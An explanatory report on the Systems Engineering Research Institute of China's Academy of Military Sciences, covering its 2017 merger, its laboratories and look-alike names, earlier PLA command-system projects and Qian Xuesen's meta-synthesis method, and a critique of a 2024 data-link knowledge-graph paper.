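# Command and information systems research at the Systems Engineering Research Institute of China's Academy of Military Sciences

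## What the institute is and what outsiders can see of it

The Systems Engineering Research Institute (系统工程研究院) is a technical institute of the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the main research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Part of its work concerns the software, databases and networks that commanders use to follow events, plan and give orders. The institute became part of AMS in a 2017 reorganization. It publishes little about itself, so outsiders learn about its work from patents, papers, recruitment notices and directories compiled by foreign analysts. Some material that appears to be about the institute is actually about AMS as a whole or another body with a similar title.

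### From a sensor report to an order

A command information system is the software, databases and networks through which commanders receive information, plan and issue orders. In an invented example, a coastal radar picks up an unidentified ship. The station turns the echo into a short report in a fixed format, with position, course, speed and time, and sends it over the network to a headquarters. Software there checks the report against the database, which contains a patrol aircraft's report of a ship near the same spot four minutes earlier. The software has to determine whether the reports describe two ships or one ship seen twice. It matches both to one ship and merges them into a single track on the map.

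A staff officer then asks which patrol boats could get there within an hour. The software checks the boats' positions, fuel and current tasks and shows two that could, with their arrival times. The commander picks one. The system fills in an order in the standard format, sends it and logs the boat's acknowledgement. The boat reports its position over the same network as it moves, so the commander can see whether it is following the order.

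Most of the difficulty is in mundane details. If the clocks on the radar and the aircraft differ slightly, the matching step goes wrong. If the navy's software stores a ship's identity in a form that the army's software cannot read, the shared map is incomplete. In 2003 the PLA began the integrated command platform, a shared computing platform meant to pass information between units and services. Systems engineering, the discipline in the institute's name, is largely about getting separately built parts to work together.

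The step that offered the commander two boats is decision support, which is software that assesses a situation, or proposes and compares plans, and leaves the choice to a person. Command and control is the wider activity of directing forces, from assessing the situation to following up an order, and an army can do it with paper maps. In the example, AI could match the two reports, guess what the ship intends, or rank the boats. A paper on "AI for command" may deal with any one of these tasks, and a better way of matching radar tracks is a much smaller advance than a machine that plans operations.

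### The 2017 merger

AMS was founded in 1958, and for most of its history its scholars worked on military theory and wrote the PLA's internal guidelines for using forces, which Western armies call doctrine. The research institutes that later brought it engineers were under the PLA's general departments, the central organs for staff, political, logistics and armament work. The military reform that began in late 2015 abolished those departments, so their institutes needed a new parent organization.

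*China's "New" Academy of Military Science*, a 2019 China Brief article by Joel Wuthnow, describes the reorganisation of the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS). Wuthnow is an analyst outside China who studies the People's Liberation Army mostly from open Chinese-language sources. In July 2017 Xi Jinping presented new flags to the leaders of AMS and two military universities and urged AMS to become a world-class research institution. AMS then took in six institutes that had belonged to the general departments: the Systems Engineering Research Institute and institutes for military medicine, defence science and technology innovation, chemical defence, defence engineering and military law. It kept its theorists and regrouped them in a War Institute and a Military Political Work Institute, for a total of eight institutes.

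The Central Military Commission, the top military command body, appointed Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun as president of AMS. Yang held a doctorate in engineering and had run the National University of Defense Technology. Wuthnow treats his appointment as a sign of the academy's new technical focus. AMS dropped one grade in formal rank, from the level of a theatre command's leader to that of a deputy leader, but continued to report directly to the commission.

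The merger changed the engineers' affiliation more than their work, at least at first. Wuthnow points out that the predecessor organizations already had innovative projects under way, which would have continued without the consolidation. A search for AMS's Systems Engineering Research Institute returns a record that starts around 2017, but the research itself began earlier. Earlier work by the same people would carry the name of an older unit.

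Academy-wide figures from those years also reveal little about the institute. China Brief cites official reports that AMS hired 120 civilian technical researchers in 2017 and had more than 3,300 research tasks in progress by May 2018, but neither figure is broken down by institute. In 2018, Chinese media credited AMS researchers with a "coal-based diesel" for ground equipment. The Systems Engineering Research Institute may well have developed it, since logistics is part of its work, but the reported credit goes to AMS and can't be assigned to the institute.

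### Structure and laboratories

AMS's profile of itself, which Peking University posted online as *军事科学院简介* (2021), includes information systems among the academy's fields, along with equipment technology, engineering, medicine and chemical defence. It lists more than 60 main disciplines, six state key laboratories and over 200 laboratories of military, provincial or ministerial rank. It names neither the Systems Engineering Research Institute nor the institutes that run the laboratories.

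The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) provides the most specific listing. In its database of China's defence research bodies, it lists two laboratories under the Systems Engineering Research Institute. Both are Defense Science and Technology Key Laboratories, part of a network that China set up in 1991 as the military counterpart to its civilian State Key Laboratories. One works on information system security technology. The other is titled Weapons and Equipment Systems Research and is also called the National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation.

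The Chinese word that CASI translates as "systems" in the second title, 体系, usually means a system made up of other systems, such as the whole collection of radars, ships, missiles and networks and how they fit together, rather than any one weapon. A laboratory with that title plausibly uses simulation to study which mix of equipment the PLA should have. CASI lists sister laboratories for the army, the navy and the air force, with nearly the same title plus the service's name. The institute's laboratory has no service name in its title, which suggests that it covers all the services, though this is an inference from a name.

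Both subjects border on command. A headquarters network has to be secure before anyone can trust orders sent over it, and a simulation built to compare weapons could also help to compare plans. But neither laboratory has command in its title. The one that does is the defence laboratory for C4ISR technology (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), which CASI's database lists under the 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company. Another laboratory, for information systems engineering, belongs jointly to the National University of Defense Technology and institutes of two state companies, including the 28th. On this evidence, the Systems Engineering Research Institute is one of several places where China does command research, and it also works on security, weapons analysis and logistics.

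The directories give almost no information about the Systems Engineering Research Institute's subordinate institutes. CASI lists only the two laboratories there, but it names more than a dozen institutes and laboratories, from toxicology to blood transfusion, under the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which is also part of AMS. The *China Defence Universities Tracker*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, gives even less detail. It names the Systems Engineering Research Institute as a subsidiary of AMS and provides a long list of the academy's major laboratories, but does not identify any of them as the institute's.

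China Brief reports that the institute and the China Aerospace Academy of Systems Science and Engineering sponsored a joint research centre in 2018. The two organisations' names are similar enough to be confused.

### Names and look-alikes

The institute has no single English name. 系统工程研究院 can reasonably be translated as "Systems Engineering Research Institute", "System Engineering Institute", "Institute of Systems Engineering" or "Academy of Systems Engineering", so a search for one name will miss papers filed under another. The table lists these names alongside the organizations most easily mistaken for the institute.

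| Name as it may appear | Which body it is |
|---|---|
| 军事科学院系统工程研究院; Institute of Systems Engineering, Academy of Military Sciences | The institute |
| 北京系统工程研究所; Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering | Another name for the institute, or perhaps for a part or forerunner of it |
| 国防科技创新研究院; National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology | A different AMS institute, with centres for AI and unmanned systems |
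| 空军研究院系统工程所; Institute of Systems Engineering, Air Force Research Academy | An air force unit outside AMS |
| China Aerospace Academy of Systems Science and Engineering | The institute's partner in the 2018 research centre |
| 中国船舶工业系统工程研究院; Systems Engineering Research Institute | A shipbuilding-industry institute that works on naval systems |

Of the institute's possible names, "Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering" is the least certain. CASI treats it as an alias of the whole institute. But the Chinese name ends in 研究所, which normally means a single research institute, while the AMS body is a 研究院, a larger organization that may contain several of them. English uses "institute" for both. An older paper from the Beijing institute may therefore come from a forerunner or from one component, so it is safer to cite the paper under the institute name it gives.

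For AI research, the most important institute to distinguish from the Systems Engineering Research Institute is another part of AMS, the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. ASPI describes the academy as pursuing AI and unmanned systems through the National Innovation Institute, and lists an Artificial Intelligence Research Center and an Unmanned Systems Research Center under it. A news report that "AMS researchers" have built an AI system is, if anything, more likely to refer to the National Innovation Institute. Only an author address, a patent applicant or a named official can justify crediting the Systems Engineering Research Institute instead.

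The air force unit is harder to distinguish from the AMS institute because their laboratories are similar as well as their names. The air force unit's key laboratory simulates complex aviation systems, while the AMS institute's simulates complex systems. CASI notes that laboratories in this network commonly drop the word "Defense" from their names, so a paper's address line may not show that the laboratory is military.

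The shipbuilders' institute is harder still to tell apart, since its English name can be identical. It belongs to the state shipbuilding industry, not the PLA, but it works on naval combat systems, which are so close to command systems that a paper's topic won't show which institute it came from. A list of research partners at the Beijing Institute of Technology, a university with close defence ties, includes one identified only as "Systems Engineering Research Institute", with no parent body and its type marked as unknown. This could be the AMS institute, the shipbuilders' or a third. Without a Chinese name, a street address or an author whose career is on record elsewhere, such an entry is not evidence about any of them.

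### What each kind of document can show

Even if the name confirms that a document comes from the institute, how much the document proves depends on what kind it is.

A patent application lists the applicant, the inventors and the filing date, and describes the invention in enough detail for a specialist to follow. It is good evidence of what the applicant's engineers had worked out by that date, but poor evidence of what happened afterwards, because applicants don't have to build an invention to patent it and the PLA has no duty to adopt it. China also handles secret defence patents through a separate channel, so outsiders can read only the patents that someone considered harmless enough to publish. China's patent office normally publishes an application about 18 months after filing, so a search in late 2026 will miss a good part of what applicants filed in 2025 and 2026.

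Journal articles are better for judging whether a method works, because authors usually have to report a test. How much the test shows depends on its data. An algorithm that assigns aircraft to targets well in a small simulated battle, where every position is exact and every report arrives on time, may do badly with the late and contradictory reports that reach a real headquarters. If four of five authors work at a civilian university and the fifth at the institute, the listed affiliations show only that someone at the institute took part. A funding note may identify who set the problem and who paid, but some articles may not give this information at all.

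Conference papers tend to be shorter and published faster, and reviewers often check them less closely. Some only propose a design, with a diagram and no experiment. Conference papers are most useful for showing who works with whom and how early the institute was interested in a subject. If its staff presented on a subject in 2019, they were working on it by then.

A recruitment notice is meant to attract staff rather than report results, so the employer may overstate the importance of the work. A notice advertising for doctoral graduates in machine learning shows that the institute wanted to hire them that year, but not whether anyone took the job or what they did there. Still, notices sometimes name a subordinate unit or research direction that appears in no directory, which can be more useful than another paper because the institute is so sparsely documented.

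These documents would not normally show whether a PLA unit uses a given system. To establish that, a researcher would want a procurement record, or an exercise report that names the system, plus evidence linking the system to the institute.

The institute also belongs to the class of organizations with the least public information. The evidence comes from CASI's *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025), a 719-page directory of 98 defence key laboratories by Matthew Bruzzese of the research firm BluePath Labs. An earlier edition started from a list of 60 laboratories that circulated online, apparently copied from a Chinese government page that has since disappeared. Removing duplicates and laboratories that had lost their status left 56, and the new edition added 42. The project searched for each laboratory's research topics, funding, equipment, staff, partners and aliases.

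The amount of public information CASI found varied widely, roughly according to who ran the laboratory. University laboratories were generally the most open about their work, followed by those of state-owned companies and then military-run ones. The 42 laboratories new to the directory generally had less public information than the original group, which CASI thinks is probably why some of them had been missed before. The directory records what Chinese officials and researchers emphasize, and CASI says it does not try to assess how far their research has progressed.

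Counting papers is therefore a bad way to measure the institute's effort. A university laboratory will nearly always publish more than a military one, whatever the two are doing. Gaps in publication are just as hard to interpret. If the institute's staff publish on a subject for three years and then stop, they may have dropped it, or the work may have become important enough to classify.

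## Command systems before the 2017 merger

Before the merger, Chinese researchers tried to improve military command in two very different ways. One was the integrated command platform, a large engineering project that connected the services' existing software. The other was a method for making difficult strategic decisions, devised by the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, in which experts argue over computer models until they agree. Neither began under the institute's present name, so the institute's connection to each needs separate evidence.

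### The integrated command platform

The main account in English, *Enabling Information-Based System of System Operations* by Pollpeter, Anderson and colleagues (2014), is based on Chinese publications. It dates the PLA's search for real interoperability between its services to 1999. Interoperability means that separately built systems can exchange information and use what they receive. Many of the PLA's systems were quite capable on their own but worked poorly with others, and rivalry between the services made the problem worse.

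Earlier command systems had also lacked proper software requirements. Developers didn't know what their military clients needed, and the clients didn't understand joint operations well enough to explain it.

In 2003 the General Staff Department's 61st Research Institute took on the job, which lasted six years. The institute belonged to the department's communications branch, later renamed the Informatization Department, and had built command systems before.

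The result was a shared computing environment between existing systems. A unit can receive and process tens of thousands of pieces of data from different sources at once, and users in different services and at different levels of command can add to or look up the same information. Pollpeter and colleagues compare its aim to that of the Global Information Grid, the US Defense Department's network for giving forces information wherever they are.

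The chief designer, Wang Jianxin, split the work between a common core and the programs that run on it. The 61st built a single core for everyone. Each service then developed its own applications, with its own targets and deadlines, under the 61st's overall guidance. An air force planner and a supply officer could therefore use quite different programs that drew on the same data. The split kept the 61st's share of the work small enough to finish, and it gave the services a reason to cooperate, since they kept control of the software they used every day.

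The 61st seems to have relied heavily on adapting older software for the platform. Chinese guidance for such projects recommended that 80 percent of the software be mature and only 20 percent new, but the platform's actual proportions are unknown. Where existing software wasn't good enough, the 61st wrote its own, as it did when the network security software it started with couldn't meet the required standard. It also used open standards, which made it easier to connect other systems later and reduced the PLA's dependence on suppliers' proprietary data formats.

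### How the 61st organized the work

Pollpeter and colleagues combine slightly different Chinese accounts of a command system project into four stages. Planners first assess feasibility and settle the requirements. Developers then design, build and test the system. Next, they integrate the parts and install them with users for trials. Finally, they hand over the finished system, train people on it and maintain it. A supervising department has to approve each step. According to one Chinese source, a large project takes less than five years to complete, so the platform's six years were long by that standard.

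Before development began, the 61st set up a Requirements Assessment Center and drew on more than 1,000 military requirements documents. Military experts proposed what the platform should do, technical experts built it, and test units checked the result. Chinese writers had recommended this arrangement for years, and the platform seems to be the first large project known to have used it successfully.

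More than 300 military units, research organizations and companies took part, involving 8,000 people. The 61st acted as a kind of prime contractor. The Nanjing Military Region, a regional command at the time, played a prominent part in defining the requirements, and the North China Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state electronics company CETC, probably did much of the industrial work. The 61st also replaced older staff with younger ones, who had to compete with potential replacements to keep their jobs, a practice Pollpeter and colleagues call cutthroat by Chinese government standards.

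The 61st's contractors doubted that anyone could build the platform without a lot of foreign technology. The Nanjing region's deputy commander said that local electronics firms couldn't understand the military requirements, and researchers from the 61st had to guide them. The approvals came from the General Staff Department and the Central Military Commission. No account of these approvals mentions the General Armament Department, which handled equipment for the PLA.

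### What the platform solved

Pollpeter and colleagues judge the platform a success and describe it as the first Chinese command system that could support joint work across all the services at any level of command. The Shenyang Military Region reported results in 26 areas, including battlefield awareness, air-ground coordination and control of tactical airspace. These are the PLA's own reports, though, and the list doesn't show how much faster or better command became.

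Units complained of trouble merging their existing databases with the platform while keeping to its data standards, and connecting their own servers to it. Logistics units found little automation and not enough specialized software. Users also found the tools for collecting, searching and analysing information inadequate. Some units lacked field communications equipment and backup lines, which made it hard to command on the move.

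Many of these faults lie outside the common core, in the databases, applications and equipment of individual units, roughly where one would expect them under Wang's design. Once the services were responsible for their own applications, a service with few programmers or little interest could end up with a good core and few applications to run on it. The weak search and analysis tools also matter, because a platform can deliver every report to a headquarters and still leave the staff to work out what the reports mean.

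Later evidence suggests that the PLA had still not fully connected its systems. After the joint theatre commands were set up in 2016, *PLA Theater Joint Intelligence* described the PLA's intelligence system as still "stove-piped", meaning that information moved up and down separate channels but not easily between them. Exovera's *PLA Use of Multi Domain Mesh Networks* (2025) is more positive about the merging of information from different services. But it also describes mesh networks, in which each radio or vehicle can relay data for the others, as a way to make the PLA's different communication systems work together, which implies that the problem remained. Both judgements concern the PLA as a whole, so they don't show how well the platform itself worked.

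### Did the 61st become part of the institute?

The 61st is a plausible forerunner of the institute because it worked on command information systems and belonged to one of the general departments, from which AMS took in six institutes in 2017. But no known public document states that the 61st was one of the six or that it became part of the Systems Engineering Research Institute.

The best clue is the career of Yu Quan, a communications engineer who had worked for years on connecting the military services. China Daily's *Yu Quan* (2022) identifies Yu as a researcher at the institute and director of the Key Laboratory of Information System Security, evidently the security laboratory that CASI lists there. Yu had led development of the PLA's first software radio, which does in software much of what older radios did in circuits, and of the first generation of a tactical communications network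 shared by the army, navy and air force.

According to a staff page at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, Yu had earlier risen to chief engineer at "a certain research institute" of the Equipment Development Department. That department replaced the General Armament Department in the reform, so the unnamed institute may have been an old armament institute with no connection to the 61st. It may also have been the 61st itself, if the reform moved the 61st to the new department before AMS took it over. Yu's specialty would fit an institute from the General Staff's communications branch, but many other military institutes also employed radio engineers.

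The 61st may also have gone to the Strategic Support Force, a now-defunct PLA service for space, cyber and information warfare, rather than to AMS. Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) includes the Informatization Department, the 61st's parent, among the bodies that the PLA combined in that service. A research institute doesn't have to follow its parent department in a reorganization, but the department's move is a reason not to assume that the 61st went to AMS.

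No printed change of affiliation from the 61st institute to the AMS institute has turned up for two other senior engineers in the field, Li Deyi and Dai Hao, although a fuller search of author addresses might find one. Li, a major general and computer scientist, worked on major national electronic information systems and became honorary president of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society. His biography from Hangzhou Dianzi University mentions neither institute.

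The link is therefore a fairly weak inference, so it would be wrong to list the integrated command platform among the institute's own achievements. A paper from around 2017 with the same authors under both names would be much better evidence, and an official notice of the transfer would settle the question.

Besides the 61st, the National University of Defense Technology also developed command systems. A January article in Zhejiang Online (2016) reported that an important command and control system, which it didn't name, had entered service after five years of work by Liu Zhong's team at the university. Liu had gone to work at an artillery college when Chinese gunners still relied on slide rules and calculators, and turned to command systems after seeing how American forces used them in the 1991 Gulf War. The article credits the team with following Qian Xuesen's ideas about systems engineering,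 but it is a flattering profile of a model officer and gives no test results.

### Qian Xuesen's meta-synthesis hall

Qian had led much of China's early missile work, where systems engineering meant dividing a rocket's development among separate teams under a central design office. The 61st drew on the same tradition when it organized its 300 partners. Pollpeter and colleagues trace that arrangement to China's nuclear weapon and satellite programmes.

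Qian later turned to problems that nobody could divide up so neatly. In 1990 he, Yu Jingyuan and Dai Ruwei published a paper on what they called open complex giant systems. An economy is one example. It has a huge number of parts of many kinds that affect one another, and it exchanges goods, people and information with the outside world. A war would be another example. Such systems can't be described by a single equation or fully understood by a single expert.

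Their answer was meta-synthesis, a method that moves from qualitative judgement to quantitative results. Gu and Tang (2003), in *Some developments in the studies of Meta-Synthesis system approach*, describe it as combining information, the knowledge of different kinds of experts and quantitative methods. An early application dealt with price subsidies, pricing and wages, and a question of that kind shows how the method works:

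1. Economists, officials and other specialists discuss the question and suggest answers. One of them might argue that the state can cut a food subsidy safely if it raises wages at the same time.
2. Analysts collect the figures that bear on the suggestion, such as household spending, prices, wages and state revenue.
3. Modellers turn the experts' beliefs into equations. The claim that families buy less meat when its price rises becomes a number for how much less they buy.
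4. A computer runs the model with different policies, for instance a large subsidy cut with a small wage rise, and then the reverse.
5. The experts look at the results. If the model predicts something they find absurd, they have to work out whether the model is wrong or their own intuition is.
6. The modellers make corrections and run it again. The process stops when the experts agree that the numbers support a conclusion.

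The method is a form of decision support. The experts supply the assumptions, the computer works out consequences too complicated to follow in one's head, and the experts judge the results.

In 1992 Qian proposed a place to do all this, the "hall for workshop of meta-synthetic engineering" (HWMSE). Yu and Zhou (2005), in *Knowledge System Construction and Knowledge Creation in HWMSE*, describe its aim as joining three systems, namely human experts, machines, and stored knowledge. The stored knowledge would let a new group start from what is already known. Researchers later designed versions that ran over the internet, so the experts no longer had to be in the same room.

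The sixth step is the weak point, because experts may agree when the evidence has persuaded them, but also when they are tired or the most senior person has already spoken. Wang Danli and Dai Ruwei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences saw this difficulty, and published papers in 2001 and 2002 on how to assess agreement in a group and how its members' thinking converges. The danger of deference would presumably be greater among officers of different ranks.

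Models of military strategy are harder to check than models of economic policy. A government that changes a subsidy can compare the model's forecast with the next year's prices, but a general staff that models a war may never have a real outcome to compare with its forecast, and it cannot repeat a war to find out which assumptions mattered. The experts could therefore agree on a precise number that is wrong.

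Wang, Zheng and Liu (2021) give the fullest review of the whole effort in *Hall for Workshop of Metasynthetic Engineering*. Their cases include systems for economic policy, disaster response and strategic decisions. They find some successful applications but limited use overall, which they blame on a poor understanding of the idea and the technology of the time. All three work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Dai developed much of the hall, so they may be inclined to blame circumstances more than the idea. The philosopher Miao Dongsheng, whose work they summarize, was more critical. He argued that the method put too much weight on application and still lacked a theory of its own.

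According to the review, a group under Hu Xiaofeng at the National Defense University designed a meta-synthesis environment that could support strategic decisions. The idea also reached the air force. In *Hall for Workshop of Meta-Synthetic Engineering for the Demonstration of Airborne Equipment*, Fu proposed a hall for planning new equipment. "Demonstration" probably translates 论证, which Chinese writers also use for the feasibility stage of a command system. Neither design is evidence that commanders used a hall to make real decisions.

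AMS's own role is harder to establish. The review lists eight Chinese research groups working on the method, and none of them belongs to AMS, though a classified project could easily be missing from a survey of published research. One of the eight, the China Aerospace Academy of Systems Science and Engineering, based a water management platform on the hall. It was also the institute's partner in the 2018 research centre. The partnership may have brought Qian's method into the institute's work, but the shared centre alone doesn't show that it did.

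Wang and colleagues report that interest in the hall has revived with big data, cloud computing and AI. Sun's *From Metasynthesis to Emergent Engineering* reconsiders Qian's theory for an era of large AI models. Such models could plausibly help with the slow parts of the method, like searching old documents or turning an expert's remark into a first draft of an equation. Strategic forecasts would still be hard to check, because they concern wars that haven't happened.

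## Published research on data, decision support and AI since 2018

*Research on Data Link Knowledge Graph Technology and Its Application* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) proposes a way to connect the PLA's scattered records about its data links. The paper lists the institute as an author affiliation and explains its method in enough detail to follow. The institute has almost certainly published other papers in this field, and patents and recruitment notices could show a different mix of work, so this paper may not be representative.

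The paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2024 conference on AI, the internet and the digital economy. Its authors, Zhang Lidong and Wang Dan, both give the "Institute of Systems Engineering", AMS, in Beijing as their only affiliation. There are no university co-authors who might have done most of the work. Zhang and Wang list commercial webmail addresses, so nothing in the paper except the printed affiliation identifies their employer.

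### Scattered records

A data link is radio equipment that passes data automatically between aircraft, ships and command posts in a fixed format. A coastal radar could use one to send a ship's position to a headquarters.

China developed its data links at different times and fitted them to very different platforms, and many organizations share the job of managing them. According to Zhang and Wang, this has left the PLA unsure what data it has about this equipment. Government bodies, manufacturers and military units all produce the data, which cover the equipment's whole life, from research to scrapping. The data are often of low quality and hard to combine, and commanders can't easily use them directly.

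PLA units had similar trouble merging their databases with the integrated command platform. But Zhang and Wang focus mostly on information about the equipment, such as which projects exist and what each should achieve, and much less on the tactical messages it carries. Their system would help someone managing data links more directly than someone using them in battle.

Their solution is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as a network of things and the relationships between them. Each fact has three parts and either connects two things, as in "terminal A, fitted to, aircraft B", or gives a property of one thing, as in "terminal A, bandwidth, 2 megabits per second". Zhang and Wang suggest recording each link's type, bandwidth, delay and transmission distance this way. Every thing has a unique identifier, so terminals with similar names should stay separate.

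### Building the graph

The graph starts from structured data (records that fit into tables), which comes mainly from data management software that Zhang and Wang say is already in place. They also mention "five databases" as a source but don't name them.

Their example layout has three kinds of record, which describe a project to build a data link system, the capabilities the project should deliver, and the measurable targets for those capabilities. A project serial number links the project to its capabilities, and a target number links the capabilities to their targets. Someone who looks up a project can then find, for example, a requirement to relay messages over the horizon and a maximum delay for each message.

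An ordinary database can make these joins too. A graph is more useful when the links are numerous or irregular, because its managers can add a new kind of relationship without redesigning the tables, and users can see several steps of connection on one screen.

Unstructured data are harder to include. Zhang and Wang list reports, plans, drawings, software files, pictures, audio and video, but their method deals mainly with text, including project reports, lists of typical equipment problems and military intelligence about data links. If the method worked, it could place a report on a foreign system alongside the relevant Chinese project.

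When new information arrives, software first extracts the things, properties and relationships in it. It then merges them with the existing graph and looks for different expressions of the same fact. A unit might use a terminal's nickname, while the manufacturer uses its model number. Finally, the new entries go through a quality review, although Zhang and Wang don't say whether a person or a program does this.

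### Matching a problem report to a project

The most detailed part of the method determines whether a piece of text belongs with something already in the graph. Suppose a unit reports that a data link terminal on a patrol aircraft keeps losing its time slot, the brief interval in which it may transmit, when it switches to a new relay station. The unit suspects the antenna. The report and all the numbers below are invented, but the steps follow Zhang and Wang.

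The software splits the report into words, which takes some work in Chinese because the writing has no spaces between them. It then scores each word with TF-IDF, a standard measure of how characteristic a word is of a document. In its usual form, the formula is:

weight = (times the word occurs in the document ÷ total words in the document) × log(documents in the collection ÷ documents containing the word)

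A word scores highly if it is common in this report and rare elsewhere. If the report has 100 words and the collection has 1,000 documents, the weights (using logarithms to base 10) might look like this:

| Word | Times in the report | Documents containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| time slot | 4 | 50 | 0.052 |
| antenna | 2 | 10 | 0.040 |
| relay | 3 | 100 | 0.030 |
| aircraft | 5 | 500 | 0.015 |

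The software labels the report with words that score above a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.02, it drops "aircraft", even though that is the most frequent word, because half the documents in the collection contain it.

Zhang and Wang recognize that choosing labels by frequency alone can miss important technical terms such as "bandwidth", "time slot" and "waveform", which they say should count as labels even when they appear only a few times. Terms seem just as likely to be missed because they are too common. In a collection about data links, "bandwidth" might appear in nearly every document, which would push its weight towards zero.

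To correct for this, they propose a dictionary of technical keywords and a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different things depend on one another. The dictionary would determine the network's structure, and they would train the network on a large set of standardized problem reports to pick out labels. They don't show the network or explain how to combine its results with the TF-IDF weights, so another team would have to design much of this step itself.

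Next, the software compares the report's labels with those of existing projects. One project is an upgrade to aircraft terminals, with the labels "time slot" (0.060), "encryption" (0.050) and "relay" (0.020). The other is to replace ships' masts, with the labels "corrosion" (0.060), "mast" (0.050) and "antenna" (0.030). The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of weights point in the same direction. For a report with weights a and a project with weights b, the formula is:

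score = (a₁b₁ + … + aₖbₖ) ÷ (√(a₁² + … + aₖ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₖ²))

With positive weights, a score of 1 means the lists have the same proportions, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The method then makes a link only if the score meets a second threshold.

A great deal depends on which words go into the lists. The usual practice is to include every label from both documents and give a word a weight of zero where it is missing. Zhang and Wang instead describe taking only the words that the two documents share. The two versions give very different results here:

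| Project | Shared labels | Score from shared labels only | Score from all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft terminal upgrade | time slot, relay | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Ship mast replacement | antenna | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The mast project gets a perfect score of 1 because it shares exactly one label with the aircraft's problem report. Two lists with one positive number each always have the same proportions, so any two documents with only one label in common would get that score. With a link threshold of 0.5, the software would link the report to both projects and rank the wrong one first. If it used all the labels, it would link the report only to the terminal upgrade.

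This fault may be in the description rather than the software, since a programmer would probably notice that nearly everything had become linked to everything else. Zhang and Wang also say experience should guide later changes to the threshold, but no threshold would fix this fault, because the worst matches can have the highest possible score.

### What the user sees

If the software has made the right link, an officer who manages the terminals can type in the model name and see a web page with the terminal in the middle of a network. Around it are the upgrade project, the project's capabilities and targets, and the new problem report. The officer might notice that the project has a target for message delay but none for how quickly a terminal must regain its time slot.

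The officer now has to decide whether to ask the manufacturer for a repair, propose a new target, or wait to see if other units report the same fault. The system doesn't suggest any of these actions or compare their costs. Zhang and Wang say it would assist decision-making, but it would do so only by finding and displaying related records. This is at most a modest form of decision support, and much more limited than software that proposes a plan of operations.

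People also influence the result before the officer sees it by writing the keyword dictionary and adjusting the thresholds. If they set the link threshold too high, a relevant report will be missing from the screen, and the officer will have no obvious way to know. Setting it too low adds clutter, which is easier to spot but can make people stop using the system.

The search page runs in a web browser and uses widely available tools, including Flask for the web server, ECharts for the diagrams and Cypher for querying the graph database. This part of the design needs no specialized military technology. Security would be harder, because a graph that puts project targets, equipment faults and foreign intelligence in one place would be more sensitive than most of its separate sources. Zhang and Wang list security among the problems of managing data link information, but they describe no way to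 control which users can see which records.

### No measured result

Zhang and Wang report no real, simulated or public test data and no comparison with another method. They don't give the size of the graph or show that anyone has used it. The paper is therefore evidence that staff at the institute had worked out a design by 2024 and that they thought the PLA's equipment data needed this kind of repair.

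They do propose a way to evaluate the graph. Its managers would collect comments from users, including people from the Central Military Commission, the services and the manufacturers. The managers would then decide which qualities matter most, assess the graph on those qualities, and use the results to improve it. This could reveal whether the graph is convenient, but users may be satisfied with a search without knowing that it missed many relevant reports.

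A more direct test would take fairly little work. Specialists could take a few hundred problem reports, mark by hand which projects each one concerns, and count how many of those links the software finds and how many false ones it adds. The obvious baseline would be a plain keyword search. If the graph couldn't clearly beat that, its more elaborate matching would be hard to justify.

The method was also old-fashioned for 2024. TF-IDF dates from the 1970s and treats "lost its time slot" and "dropped out of the transmission schedule" as unrelated because they share no important words. Zhang and Wang knew of newer methods, because their review of Chinese military knowledge graphs mentions a 2019 project that reached 87 percent accuracy with a neural network and a 2020 project that combined several networks, including the language model BERT. They may have preferred word counts because these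 need little computing power and are easy to check, which would suit a closed military network, but they don't explain the choice.

They considered Chinese research on military knowledge graphs limited, slow and behind work in other fields. This admission is useful because it comes from inside AMS, though authors who propose a new method have a reason to say the field needs one.

Zhang and Wang's references are careless. They cite a paper about weaknesses in Bitcoin mining for the idea of starting from structured data, and a patent application on internet addresses in tactical networks for the step that merges different expressions of the same fact. Neither source has any evident connection to the point it is cited for. These mismatches suggest that nobody checked their paper very closely, which makes a mistake in the matching step more plausible, though they don't make the design wrong.

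### Threat assessment and planning

A later paper on assessing air threats might also involve the institute. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Air Target Threat Assessment Technology Based on Deep Learning*, rank approaching air targets by how dangerous they are to forces engaged in electronic countermeasures, such as jamming. Their co-author Zhang Lidong could well be the data-link researcher of the same name, since data links and jamming both involve military radio. But Zhang is among the most common surnames in China, and the name alone doesn't establish that the co-author worked at the institute.

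A convolutional neural network, a type best known for recognizing images, learns to produce the ranking from measures of each target's platform and the equipment it carries. The network has shortcuts that let information skip some layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. Jiang and colleagues report high accuracy in simulation.

If experts or a formula supplied the correct rankings, that accuracy measures how well the network reproduces those judgements, and a real attacker might behave in ways the experts didn't expect. Still, a threat ranking bears much more directly on command decisions than an equipment database does, because a commander with too few jammers could use it to choose which aircraft to jam first.

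Work on planning is even harder to credit to the institute. *Technical analysis of typical intelligent game system and development prospect* (Li and Li, 2020) discusses what game-playing AI could mean for command and control, but Li and Li's employer is unconfirmed. *Review on intelligent decision in the military system of systems engineering research* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) surveys AI methods for designing and evaluating whole collections of weapons. That subject is close to the one studied by the institute's simulation laboratory, but the paper's contact address is at the National University of Defense Technology.

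### Language models

No published work on large language models can yet be confirmed as the institute's. The best-known Chinese military example with an AMS connection is ChatBIT, a model for answering military questions. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists two AMS bodies other than the institute among its affiliations, the Military Science Information Research Center and the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology.

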